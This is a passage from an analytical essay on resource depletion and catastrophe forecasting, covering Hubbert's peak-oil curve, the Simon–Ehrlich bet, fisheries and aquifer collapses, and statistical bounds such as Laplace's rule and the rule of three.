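Measurements show that people are overusing many of these stocks. Jasechko and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*, examined records from 170,000 wells in 1,693 aquifer systems. They found that water levels were falling by more than half a metre a year in many places, especially under farmland in dry regions, and that the decline had sped up over four decades in 30% of regional aquifers. Some aquifers had recovered after governments changed their policies or brought in water from elsewhere.

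*Soil lifespans and how they can be extended by land use and management change* (Evans et al., 2020) compared rates of soil erosion and soil formation at sites around the world. More than 90% of the conventionally farmed soils in the study were getting thinner, and 16% had less than a century left at current rates. The sites came from existing studies, not a random sample of the world's farmland, so these percentages do not apply directly to the whole planet.

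The planetary boundaries framework covers the condition of the environment more broadly. It estimates how far people can disturb each of nine processes, such as climate change, freshwater change and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus, before the risk of serious harm begins to rise. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reported that seven were outside the safe range, with ocean acidification the latest to cross. Only ozone depletion and particles in the atmosphere were still within it. Crossing these boundaries is evidence of rising danger, but it does not establish a date for collapse.

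These well and soil measurements support the depletion view better than the old tables of metal reserves do, because buyers can replace one metal with another more easily than farmers can replace soil. They also record damage that has already happened. But a falling water table is a local problem, and a world famine would follow only if harvests failed in many regions at once and trade could not make up the difference. Neither the well records nor the soil studies give a probability for that.

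### Falling energy returns

Some writers think that energy is the shortage that would turn the others into a general collapse, because people need energy to extract everything else. Their main measure is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy spent obtaining it. The share left over for the rest of society is

1 − 1/EROI

An EROI of 50 leaves 98% of the energy produced for other uses, and an EROI of 10 still leaves 90%, so a fall from 50 to 10 makes little difference. Below 10 the share drops much faster, to 80% at an EROI of 5 and 50% at 2. As in World3, an industry can keep producing a lot while less and less of its output is available for anything else.

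*The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the world will probably have less energy in the coming decades. Companies took the cheapest oil first, so the remaining oil will cost more to extract, and output will decline before 2040. Wind turbines, solar panels and nuclear plants depend on mines, factories and lorries that now run on fossil fuels. A new mine takes 7 to 15 years to open, and past energy transitions took 50 to 70 years. Higher energy prices may not fund a faster transition, because some studies find that recessions follow when energy costs reach about 10% of world output.

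The contributor personally estimates the chance of an energy decline at more than 85% and considers a long recession highly probable. They think a breakdown of society is less likely and put no number on it. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after disasters, told the contributor that once a substitute is on the market, it will be profitable enough for companies to build it at scale. The contributor thinks investors will run short of money first.

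Recent growth in renewable power supports Denkenberger's view. According to a commenter on *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, the world added 632 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, of which only 47 gigawatts was nonrenewable, and a fifth of new cars were electric. The commenter also put the sunlight reaching the Earth at around 170,000 terawatts, against human energy use of less than 20. That rules out a shortage of energy as such, but people would still have to build the equipment to collect and store it. The commenter accepted that a fully renewable grid would be unrealistically expensive in places without plenty of hydroelectric or geothermal power.

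#### Whether an energy decline could stop AI

Data centres need electricity, and making and shipping their equipment takes oil and metals. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor therefore suggests that an energy decline could in some scenarios prevent advanced AI from being developed. They think this could even lower the overall risk of extinction, because AI, engineered diseases and severe climate damage are all dangers of a high-energy society. On that view, a foundation that paid for new energy sources to prevent a collapse might make an AI catastrophe more likely.

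Energy decline could stop an intelligence explosion only if it came first and left AI companies without enough power. An oil peak alone might not do that. As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, oil is mainly a transport fuel and power stations rarely burn it, so coal and gas matter more for data centres. AI companies could also outbid households and other industries for electricity, so an energy shortage could hurt most of the population while AI research carried on. A question proposed to Metaculus, *What is the probability AGI development will be slowed or stopped*, concerns the effect of declining net energy before 2040 on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Nobody could enter a forecast while the question awaited a moderator's approval. The contributor's 85% does not answer it, because that figure covers an energy decline at any time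 in the next few decades, including one that begins after an intelligence explosion.

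## How forecasts of resource depletion have turned out

Many forecasts of depletion are old enough to check. One of the starkest came from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill several million people in that decade, but world food output grew faster than population, partly because farmers in Asia adopted high-yielding wheat and rice. Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing quickly, but he misjudged how farmers and governments would respond.

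Forecasts about oil usually made a narrower claim, the date at which output would peak, so they are easier to score.

### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the most famous of these forecasts to the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) started from the growth of US crude output, which had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930. Ten doublings from the 1903 level would have meant 100 billion barrels a year, which no finite deposit could sustain for long. Instead of extending the growth rate, Hubbert therefore relied on two facts about any finite resource. Output begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under a graph of annual output over time is the total amount extracted, which cannot be more than the ground contains.

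To draw his production curve, Hubbert needed an estimate of the total recoverable oil. L. G. Weeks, a Standard Oil geologist, had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised that to 130 billion because companies had become better at recovering oil, then added 20 billion for offshore fields. The area under the curve had to equal this total of 150 billion barrels, of which Americans had already used 50 billion. Output was still rising, and the decline would have to be long because old fields empty slowly, so he found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked much after 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels moved the peak only to about 1970. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* calls the extra 50 billion arbitrary.

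Later users turned the hand-drawn hump into an equation, the logistic curve. Let Q be the amount extracted so far, U the total that people will ever extract, and k the growth rate at the start. Then yearly output is

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

In Hubbert's model, oil output rises until half the total has been extracted, then falls symmetrically. Output peaks at kU/4, and the time left before the peak is ln(U/Q − 1)/k, where U is the total, Q is the amount extracted so far, and k is the initial annual growth rate. A 2012 copy of Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives Hubbert's k as 6%. With a total of 200 billion barrels, output would peak at 3 billion barrels a year. Producers had extracted about 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956, so the formula puts the peak in 1973, close to the date Hubbert drew by hand.

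The formula also shows why the date can be nearly right when the total is badly wrong. Hubbert's rivals at the US Geological Survey thought the country had far more oil. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists a Survey estimate of 590 billion barrels, which Vincent McKelvey, one of its senior geologists, called conservative in 1962. Putting 590 billion into the formula gives a peak in about 1995, so almost three times as much oil delays the peak by 22 years.

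Hubbert later found a way to avoid guessing the total, U. Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), which is a straight line when plotted against Q. A forecaster can draw the line through past production data and read off U where it reaches zero. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* says this removed some of the uncertainty about reserves, but the method works only if output follows the assumed curve.

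### Success and failure in the United States

US output peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day. Producers extracted 3.5 billion barrels that year, according to Oil & Gas Journal, compared with 3 billion in Hubbert's higher curve. His lower curve, based on the total he thought more likely, put the peak five years too early. Even so, he came much closer than the Geological Survey. Rose, in *M. King Hubbert and the Myth of "Peak Oil"*, calls the forecasts prescient and describes the conflict they caused with McKelvey, which lasted well into the 1970s. By 2008 output had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day.

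US oil output then doubled and kept rising because drillers had learned to turn a well sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water, which releases oil that cannot flow to an ordinary well. According to the US Energy Information Administration, output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and averaged over 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Americans had extracted Hubbert's estimated total of 200 billion barrels by roughly 2010, counting Alaskan oil that he had left out, just before the fastest growth in the industry's history.

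Shale oil pushed output above Hubbert's curve because U depended on extraction methods as well as geology. Hubbert defined U as the oil that producers could extract by the methods then in use, and he expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak, not to delay the peak. But in Illinois, one of his own examples, oil output rose after 1905 and then declined for about 25 years, because prospectors had found most of what they could detect from surface rocks. They began using seismographs in 1937, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert even expected a third peak in Illinois, but he drew only one for the country as a whole.

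He did not predict a catastrophe, either. He wrote that a peak would not necessarily leave the United States without fuel, since other fossil fuels could supply liquids and gas, and he expected nuclear power to take over in the long run. Events have supported this view. The US economy more than tripled in size between 1970 and 2018, while the country's oil production stayed below its peak. However, the United States could import oil, which the world as a whole cannot do.

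### The moving date of the world peak

Hubbert's world forecast did worse. He assumed that the world would produce 1,250 billion barrels in total and that output would reach about two and a half times the 1955 rate, which put the peak at around 2000. Actual output in 2000 was more than four times the 1955 rate, and total extraction has since passed 1,250 billion barrels. The estimates behind his total were already changing when he published it. Weeks had put Middle Eastern oil at 155 billion barrels a few years earlier, and Hubbert used 375 billion, which he described as a rough order of magnitude.

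| Forecast | Date of peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956, US, 150 billion barrels | about 1965 | Output rose until 1970 |
| Hubbert, 1956, US, 200 billion barrels | about 1970 | Correct until shale; record passed in 2018 |
| Hubbert, 1956, world | about 2000 | Output kept rising |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, 1998, conventional oil, world | before 2010 | Growth stalled in the mid-2000s, but without a steep decline |
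| Kenneth Deffeyes, 2005, world | late 2005 | Output kept rising |
| Staniford, 2010, world | by about 2030 | Undecided |

The fourth row shows the most successful forecast of a world peak. Campbell and Laherrère, who had both worked in the oil industry, wrote about conventional oil, the kind that flows from an ordinary well. In its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, concluded that conventional crude had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day. Most of the growth in oil production since then has come from shale, Canadian oil sands and liquids separated from natural gas. The forecast was roughly right about conventional oil, but the shortage they expected didn't follow, because high prices made other kinds of oil worth extracting.

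A Project Syndicate article criticizes peak-oil theorists for repeatedly moving the date without asking why the last forecast failed. It argues that "oil will peak someday" is close to a tautology, and that a useful forecast has to give the timing, the level of demand at the peak and the shape of the decline. It attributes the error to treating reserves as the whole resource, although most of the recent growth in reserves came from known fields and better recovery rather than new discoveries.

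In the essay on Resilience, Staniford called a peak later than around 2030 "pretty much inconceivable". That date is still a few years away, and he may turn out to be right about it for a reason he did not have in mind.

### A peak in supply or a peak in demand

Oil output can peak because producers cannot extract more, or because buyers no longer want more. Staniford meant the first kind of peak. Output falls in both cases, but the price differs. A shortage of supply drives the price up, and people go without. When demand falls instead, the price stays low and oil stays in the ground because nobody will pay to extract it.

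The IEA's newest scenarios are mainly about demand. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article, lists three main ones. The Current Policies Scenario counts only measures already in force, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have firmly developed. Net-Zero Emissions by 2050 works backwards from a target of 1.5°C of warming in 2100, so it describes what meeting the target would take rather than where present policies lead. Under Stated Policies in the 2026 *Outlook*, oil demand rises from 102 million barrels a day in 2025 to about 103 million by 2030 and then declines, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) puts demand at just over 101 million in 2035. The article also describes a new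 case in which governments respond to this year's oil crisis by electrifying faster. In that case, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, with electric vehicles replacing more than 11 million.

Under Current Policies, demand does not peak before 2050. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that the previous edition showed demand rising to 113 million barrels a day by 2050, and that OPEC, the exporters' organisation, expected 123 million. Evans says that the main scenarios changed little between the two editions. Whether it is reasonable to expect a peak before about 2030 therefore depends on assumptions about policy. Carbon Brief's *IEA* article on the 2025 edition quotes the agency's warning that none of its scenarios is a forecast.

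A supply peak remains possible. Output from old fields falls every year, and S&P Global's *IEA sees global oil demand rising until 2050 under current policies* (2025) reports the IEA's estimate that the world will need new projects producing 25 million barrels a day within a decade to keep the market balanced. If companies don't invest because they expect demand to fall, and demand then holds up, there will be a shortage even though plenty of oil remains underground.

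#### The shortage of 2026

War in the Middle East has since shown some effects of a large oil shortage. Fighting curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. At the worst point, global supply was down by 16 million barrels a day, the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026). By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of output, about 27 days of world consumption. Households ran short of bottled cooking gas, and the closure also interrupted fertiliser supplies.

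The world economy did not collapse. TASS reports that, according to the IEA, oil prices rose less than the size of the disruption would suggest because countries released record amounts from emergency stocks, Gulf exporters found other routes and producers elsewhere pumped more. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) cites IEA monthly figures showing that world supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day in October.

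This is stronger evidence than any regional peak that the world can absorb a sudden loss of oil, but it is weaker evidence about depletion, because emergency stocks can cover a gap of months but not decades, and producers elsewhere could help because their own fields were not running out. Depletion would also reduce supply far more slowly, which leaves time to replace cars and power stations. The 1970s are a better guide to that kind of adjustment. After the Iranian Revolution and the start of the Iran–Iraq War, world oil demand fell by about 10% over four years, then grew more slowly than before. Trend's *Oil demand decline in 2026 comparable to previous four largest shocks* (2026) reports that the IEA sees similar changes now, as buyers switch to gas and electricity. A shortage, or the fear of one, can therefore help to cause a peak in demand.

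### Julian Simon's argument

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that scarcity normally produces this kind of response. Critics often oversimplify his position as the claim that the Earth contains unlimited copper.

1. People do not want copper for its own sake. They want what it does, such as carrying a telephone call, and other materials may do the same job.
2. How much of that service the Earth can supply depends on knowledge as well as on tonnes of ore, so nobody can calculate it from the ore alone.
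3. When copper becomes scarce its price rises. Anyone who can find more, use less, recycle it or replace it then stands to make money.
4. Some of them succeed, and their discoveries remain in use after the shortage has passed. The service often ends up cheaper than it was before the shortage began.

Forecasts of depletion have often been too pessimistic because forecasters assume that technology stays fixed or, as in the World3 runs, improves only once, while the shortages they predict give people a reason to keep improving it. This also implies that a falling price is better evidence about scarcity than a shrinking reserve, since the price reflects what buyers and sellers know about substitutes as well as about ore.

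In *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990), the economist Richard Norgaard found a gap in that last step. Prices reveal scarcity only if traders already know about it, and if they do, one could simply ask them. Prices also carry little information about the distant future. At an interest rate of 5%, a barrel of oil that will sell for $100 in fifty years is worth less than $9 to its owner today, so even an owner who foresees a severe shortage has little reason to hold oil back for it. Simon's fourth step is itself an extrapolation. Inventors have often found substitutes, which is good evidence that they will find one for the next scarce metal, but weaker evidence that they could solve a shortage of several essentials at once.

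### The bet

In 1980 Simon offered a bet on the price of raw materials to anyone who expected growing scarcity, and let them choose the materials. Ehrlich accepted, together with the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September they bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. Simon took the greater risk, because his possible loss had no limit, while the group could lose at most $1,000.

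World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket of metals had lost about 58% of its real value. John Tierney's *Betting on the Planet* (*New York Times Magazine*, 1990) described some causes that fit Simon's argument, such as fibre-optic cables replacing copper wire, but also the collapse of an international tin cartel, which had little to do with invention.

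The bet lasted only ten years, a short time in metal markets, and began in 1980, at the end of a decade of high commodity prices. Ehrlich pointed out that the prices of the same five metals had risen between 1950 and 1975. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won just over 60% of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham extended the original bet to 2011, near the top of a boom driven by Chinese demand, and found that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

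The outcome of the bet depends on how prices are measured as well as when it starts. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, divided the price of each metal by wages to show how long someone would have to work to buy it. On that measure, Simon would have won about 70% of the ten-year periods since 1900. Both percentages are less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 and one that starts in 1951 share nine years of prices. The years from 1900 to 2008 contain only about eleven separate decades, and eleven tosses of a fair coin produce seven or more heads over a quarter of the time.

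The reruns still support Simon's general case reasonably well, since wages have mostly risen faster than metal prices over the long run. But they also show that the bet was not a decisive experiment. No result could have settled the argument about catastrophe, because the bet tracked only metal prices, which could have risen without a famine or fallen while fisheries and soils collapsed.

In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and thought most of the proposed trends might or might not affect it, so the two sides could not agree on what would count as being right.

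### Phosphate and the size of a reserve

Phosphate rock seems a harder case for Simon, because crops need phosphorus and no other element can replace it. In *The Story of Phosphorus* (2009), Cordell, Drangert and White fitted a Hubbert curve to the world's phosphate reserves and projected that output would peak in about 2033. They warned that food production was at risk.

Early in 2010 the US Geological Survey listed world phosphate rock reserves of 16 billion tonnes, and a year later it listed 65 billion. Nearly all of the increase was in Morocco and Western Sahara, whose reserves went from 5.7 billion tonnes to 50 billion. The International Fertilizer Development Center, a research organisation, had reviewed technical reports on known deposits and counted much more of the rock as worth mining. At the mining rates of the time, the world's reserves would last more than 350 years, up from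 about 100. Cordell and colleagues recalculated the peak in production in 2011 and put it between 2051 and 2092.

Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije (2014) disputed the new figure in *Recent Revisions of Phosphate Rock Reserves and Resources*. They argued that the reassessment had used looser definitions, so the total now included rock that earlier surveys would have classed only as a resource. If they are right, the first figure was too low or the second is too high, depending on the purpose. Revisions can also lower estimates. Hubbert reported that estimates of the world's coal had dropped from about 6,000 billion tonnes to 2,500 billion because geologists had begun to leave out thin and deep beds and to allow for coal lost in mining.

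Companies and agencies measure a mine's yearly output by weighing the rock that leaves it. The size of a reserve is a judgement that depends partly on how much anyone has spent on exploration. A mining company with fifty years of ore has little reason to look for more. Forecasters who combine output and reserve figures get a depletion date that seems as well measured as the output, but its accuracy depends mostly on the reserve figure.

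### Where depletion did bite

Some resources have declined much as pessimists feared. People fished for cod off Newfoundland for nearly five centuries. Catches of the northern stock reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign factory trawlers worked the area. Canada took control of most of the grounds in 1977 and set quotas, but the stock kept shrinking, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, and the province's population fell by about a tenth over the next decade. The government expected the closure to last two years, but it did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

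Good data did not prevent the collapse of the cod stock, and some of the data made it worse. Government scientists relied partly on how much fish commercial boats caught per hour, which stayed reassuringly high almost until the end. Catches held up because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that crews could find with sonar.

Groundwater has followed a similar course in places. *Tapping Unsustainable Groundwater Stores for Agricultural Production* (Steward and colleagues, 2013) estimated that farmers in western Kansas had used 30% of the water in their part of the High Plains aquifer by 2010 and would use another 39% within fifty years if the trend continued. Depletion has gone further in Saudi Arabia, which pumped ancient groundwater to irrigate wheat in the desert and by the early 1990s was one of the world's larger wheat exporters. The government then decided that the water was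 more valuable than the crop, and it stopped buying domestic wheat in 2016. The country could afford to import wheat, so its people did not starve.

Simon's mechanism failed in these cases because parts of it were missing. Cod in the sea had no price. The owner of an oil field can leave oil in the ground and sell it when the price rises, but a crew that left a fish alone could not expect to catch it later, since another boat would probably take it first. A higher cod price only gave everyone more reason to go out. Kansas farmers own or hold rights to their water, but they mostly pay only for the energy to pump it, and what one farmer saves may flow towards a neighbour's well. Diners could switch to another fish, but villages that depended on cod had no substitute to sell. Snow crab and shrimp eventually made Newfoundland's catch valuable again, but the industry supported far fewer jobs.

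Oil and metals have the longest and best statistics of any resources, but their prices and owners also make a sudden collapse less likely. The resources most likely to collapse tend to have shorter or less reliable records. This weakens the case for ranking depletion above AI because of its data, since much of that data concerns the less dangerous part of the risk.

### How far along the chain the record reaches

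The data support the first link well. People know how much oil, copper and phosphate rock they extract, but much less about how much remains. The evidence for the second link, that supply falls faster than users can adapt, is strong for fisheries and aquifers without effective limits, and for single oil regions under a given technology. For world supplies of oil and metals, most forecasts that have come due were wrong. Forecasts for conventional crude were partly right, but the expected shortage did not follow.

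The evidence on the third link, from shortage to mass death, includes local disasters but no global case. When Newfoundland lost its main industry, the rest of Canada paid benefits and took in migrants. Saudi Arabia could buy wheat on the world market. A global shortage would remove that outside help, so the survival of these places is weak evidence of how the world would manage. The oil shock of 2026 was global, and it is evidence against the idea that any large loss of energy would bring down industrial society. But it lasted only months, while the forecast of collapse concerns an unending decline. Fifty years of production figures contain no evidence on the fourth link, whether industrial society would recover from such a collapse.

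## What can be inferred when the event has never happened

A catastrophe's absence from the record is evidence about its probability if it could have happened while people were keeping the record. In the 81 years since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. If the risk of nuclear war had been 50% a year, one would almost certainly have broken out by now. Two short formulas can be used to estimate the risk from a record like this.

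### Laplace's rule and the rule of three

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the older formula in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that before seeing any data someone considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the event then occurs s times in n trials, Bayes' rule weights each value of p in proportion to p^s(1 − p)^(n − s). The average of p under those weights is

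(s + 1)/(n + 2)

For nuclear war, if each year counts as a trial, s is 0 and n is 81, so the formula gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. It in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without, much as BeerAdvocate added imaginary reviews to every beer.

The estimated yearly risk falls with each year that passes without nuclear war, which matters over long periods. Under Laplace's assumptions, after n years without a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for m more years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next century (n = 81, m = 100), that is 82/182, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of nuclear war. Keeping the yearly risk fixed at 1.2% would give 70%.

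The answer also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, gives 0.6% for the next year instead of 1.2%.

The rule of three needs no prior. It looks for the value of p that would make the quiet record surprising. The chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn = ln 20, or very nearly 3, so the approximate 95% upper bound on p is

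3/n

For nuclear war, the upper bound on the yearly risk is 3/81, or 3.7%. If the risk had been higher than that every year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been below 5%.

Both formulas assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that if the event has not happened yet, its probability in the next year is always the same. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, point out that if the rate varies, a bound of this kind applies only to its average over the period. They also quote President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The record is consistent with a one-in-three risk in 1962 and very little since, or with a low risk for decades followed by a high one now.

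The assumption is even less suited to resource depletion. A driver who has gone 500 kilometres without running out of petrol should not use Laplace's rule to put the chance of running out in the next kilometre at 1 in 502, because the tank is emptier than it was at the start. People who forecast a collapse through depletion argue that industrial society is running down its resources in the same way, so two centuries without a collapse are little evidence against them. They would still need separate evidence that those resources are nearly exhausted, and the record of reserve estimates suggests how difficult that is to show.

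### A technology that does not exist yet

There have been no trials of what would follow an intelligence explosion, so s and n are both 0 and Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half.

With no record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of one half, whatever the unit of time. A forecaster who counts in years therefore gets a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year after a system that could cause one appears, while one who counts in centuries gets 50% for the whole first century. Counting in days gives 50% for the first day and, by the same rule, 365/366, or 99.7%, for the first year. The unit hardly matters when the record is long. For nuclear war, counting the years since 1945 as 972 months still gives about 1.2% a year. With no record, the estimate is just the prior, and a flat prior for each day is a very different belief from a flat prior for each year.

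The rule of three gives no bound when there have been no trials, since 3/0 is undefined. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in zero trials is 1 however dangerous the technology is, so the record can't rule out any level of risk. A short record wouldn't help much either. The exact 95% upper bound on the annual probability would be 95% after one year without a catastrophe, and still 26% after ten.

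Starting the count earlier would avoid the zero, but it would include years that were not trials of the danger in question. AI research began as a field in 1956, and 70 years without an AI catastrophe would give 1/72, or 1.4% a year. Yet no computer of the 1970s could have escaped human control. The forecaster has to choose which years or machines to count as comparison cases, because the formula doesn't determine this.

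It is also a mistake to treat one half, or any other sizeable probability, as the modest answer when one knows nothing. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines Ed, who is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks 1% would be overconfident, so he answers 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

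### Humanity's record of survival

The record is far longer for natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the time that humans have already survived to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together. This bound includes causes that scientists have not thought of, which a list of asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers could miss.

If the extinction rate is μ a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three again, and the upper bound is about 1 in 67,000 a year for the 200,000 years since the earliest securely dated modern humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead asked which rates would make humanity's survival ten times, or a million times, less likely than it would be at a rate close to zero.

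| Starting point | Years survived | Bound at one-tenth likelihood | Bound at one-millionth likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest of these bounds, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to only 0.7% a century. Other evidence is consistent with these bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

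The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Humans spent nearly all of those 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, laboratories that modify viruses, or computers, so most of the record covers years when these could not have caused a catastrophe. The same is true of running short of oil or phosphate rock, since nobody depended on either until recently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks that humans create.

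Their result does make claims about partly natural dangers somewhat harder to defend. Anyone who says that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made the danger at least 14 times worse than it was for early humans, or 870 times worse under the strictest bound. That may be true, but anyone who claims it needs to give reasons.

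### Bounds and estimates

The figure of 1 in 87,000 is an upper limit. The true rate could be a thousand times lower and humanity's past would probably look the same. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stressed the difference between an upper limit and the true risk when discussing physicists' argument that a particle collider was safe because the Moon had survived similar natural collisions. Such arguments infer a limit on the risk from the absence of something that observers would expect to have seen if the risk were higher, and they are consistent with a true risk of zero.

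Kent thought that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether the risk would be acceptable if it equalled the bound. He compared risks by the average number of deaths they imply. With eight billion people alive, an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year implies an average of about 92,000 deaths a year, which is not negligible. If the annual risk of nuclear war equalled its 3.7% bound, a war would be more likely than not within 19 years. So 81 years without nuclear war are not enough by themselves to reassure anyone, though they are not evidence that the risk is as high as 3.7%.

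Kent's test is deliberately strict. Used alone, it would reject every new technology, because with no trials the bound is 100%. Kent accepted that a weak bound could still be part of a good case for safety if theoretical arguments supported it.

A list that mixed bounds with estimates would also be badly misleading. Ten years of a new technology without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 26%, and 81 years without nuclear war give 3.7%. Ranking the two by these bounds would put the newer danger first only because people had observed it for less time.

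### From small events to large ones

Scientists can use small asteroids to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth because the number of asteroids falls with size in a regular way, described by a size-frequency law. A simple version is a power law, in which the frequency of impacts by objects at least D across is proportional to D^(−b).

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide, and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres wide. Impacts are therefore 12 times rarer when the minimum width is five times larger, so the power-law exponent b is ln 12/ln 5, or about 1.54. Doubling the minimum width to 10 kilometres should make impacts another 2.9 times rarer, or about one every 17 million years.

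That is much too frequent according to the figures Ord used, which imply about one such impact every 150 million years. The two starting figures come from different studies, and an error in either changes the line's slope. The extrapolation is useful partly because astronomers can correct the line using their counts of large asteroids.

A size-frequency law also has to hold beyond the largest event in the data. Suppose that one event in 100 exceeds size 10, and that a power law and an exponential law both fit this. The chance of exceeding size 100 is then 1 in 10,000 under the power law with b equal to 2, but 1 in 10²⁰ under the exponential law. When the data include only small events, the estimate for large ones can therefore depend heavily on which law is chosen. Beard and colleagues cite power laws for deaths from biological weapons and for solar flares, and an exponential law for deaths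 from influenza.

titotal shows how far this can go wrong with a set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a power law closely. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the line fits the data over three powers of ten and has to continue for seven more. A slight downward curve would cut the result a thousandfold or more. The slope also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven powers of ten, a change of 1 in the slope changes the answer by a factor of ten million.

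The process behind the law must also stay the same over time and across sizes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, warn that most of the Moon's large craters date from an unusually heavy bombardment around four billion years ago, so counting them would distort estimates of the present impact rate. Asteroids otherwise meet the condition well, because large and small ones move under the same gravity. Resource shortages don't, because outside help softens local shortages but would be missing in a worldwide one. Even a good law for local shortages would therefore be of little use for predicting a global one.

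### Near misses and AI incidents

A record with no disasters may still contain near misses, and the risk analyst Gordon Woo has argued that forecasters should use them. In his example, which Beard and colleagues describe, an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. A century of observations would then have a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of containing no impact, but astronomers would have seen such asteroids pass by. Someone who looked only at impacts might conclude that the risk was zero.

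Astronomers can estimate the impact rate from those passes. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so, ignoring the pull of gravity, about 100 asteroids pass through it for every one that hits. In Woo's example, there would be about 40 passes in the century. An astronomer who counted 40 could divide by 100 and recover the rate of 0.4% a year without having seen an impact.

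Nobody knows how many times a nuclear war could have started, so there is no total to divide by when estimating its probability. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies the risk, treated a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis as a chain of four events and multiplied their probabilities. History offers some evidence on how often the early events occur. The last step, from a crisis in which one side has used a nuclear weapon to full-scale war, has never happened, so its probability has to be estimated by judgement. Unlike an asteroid passing close to Earth, a nuclear near miss is also ambiguous, because it may show either that the world was lucky or that the safeguards worked.

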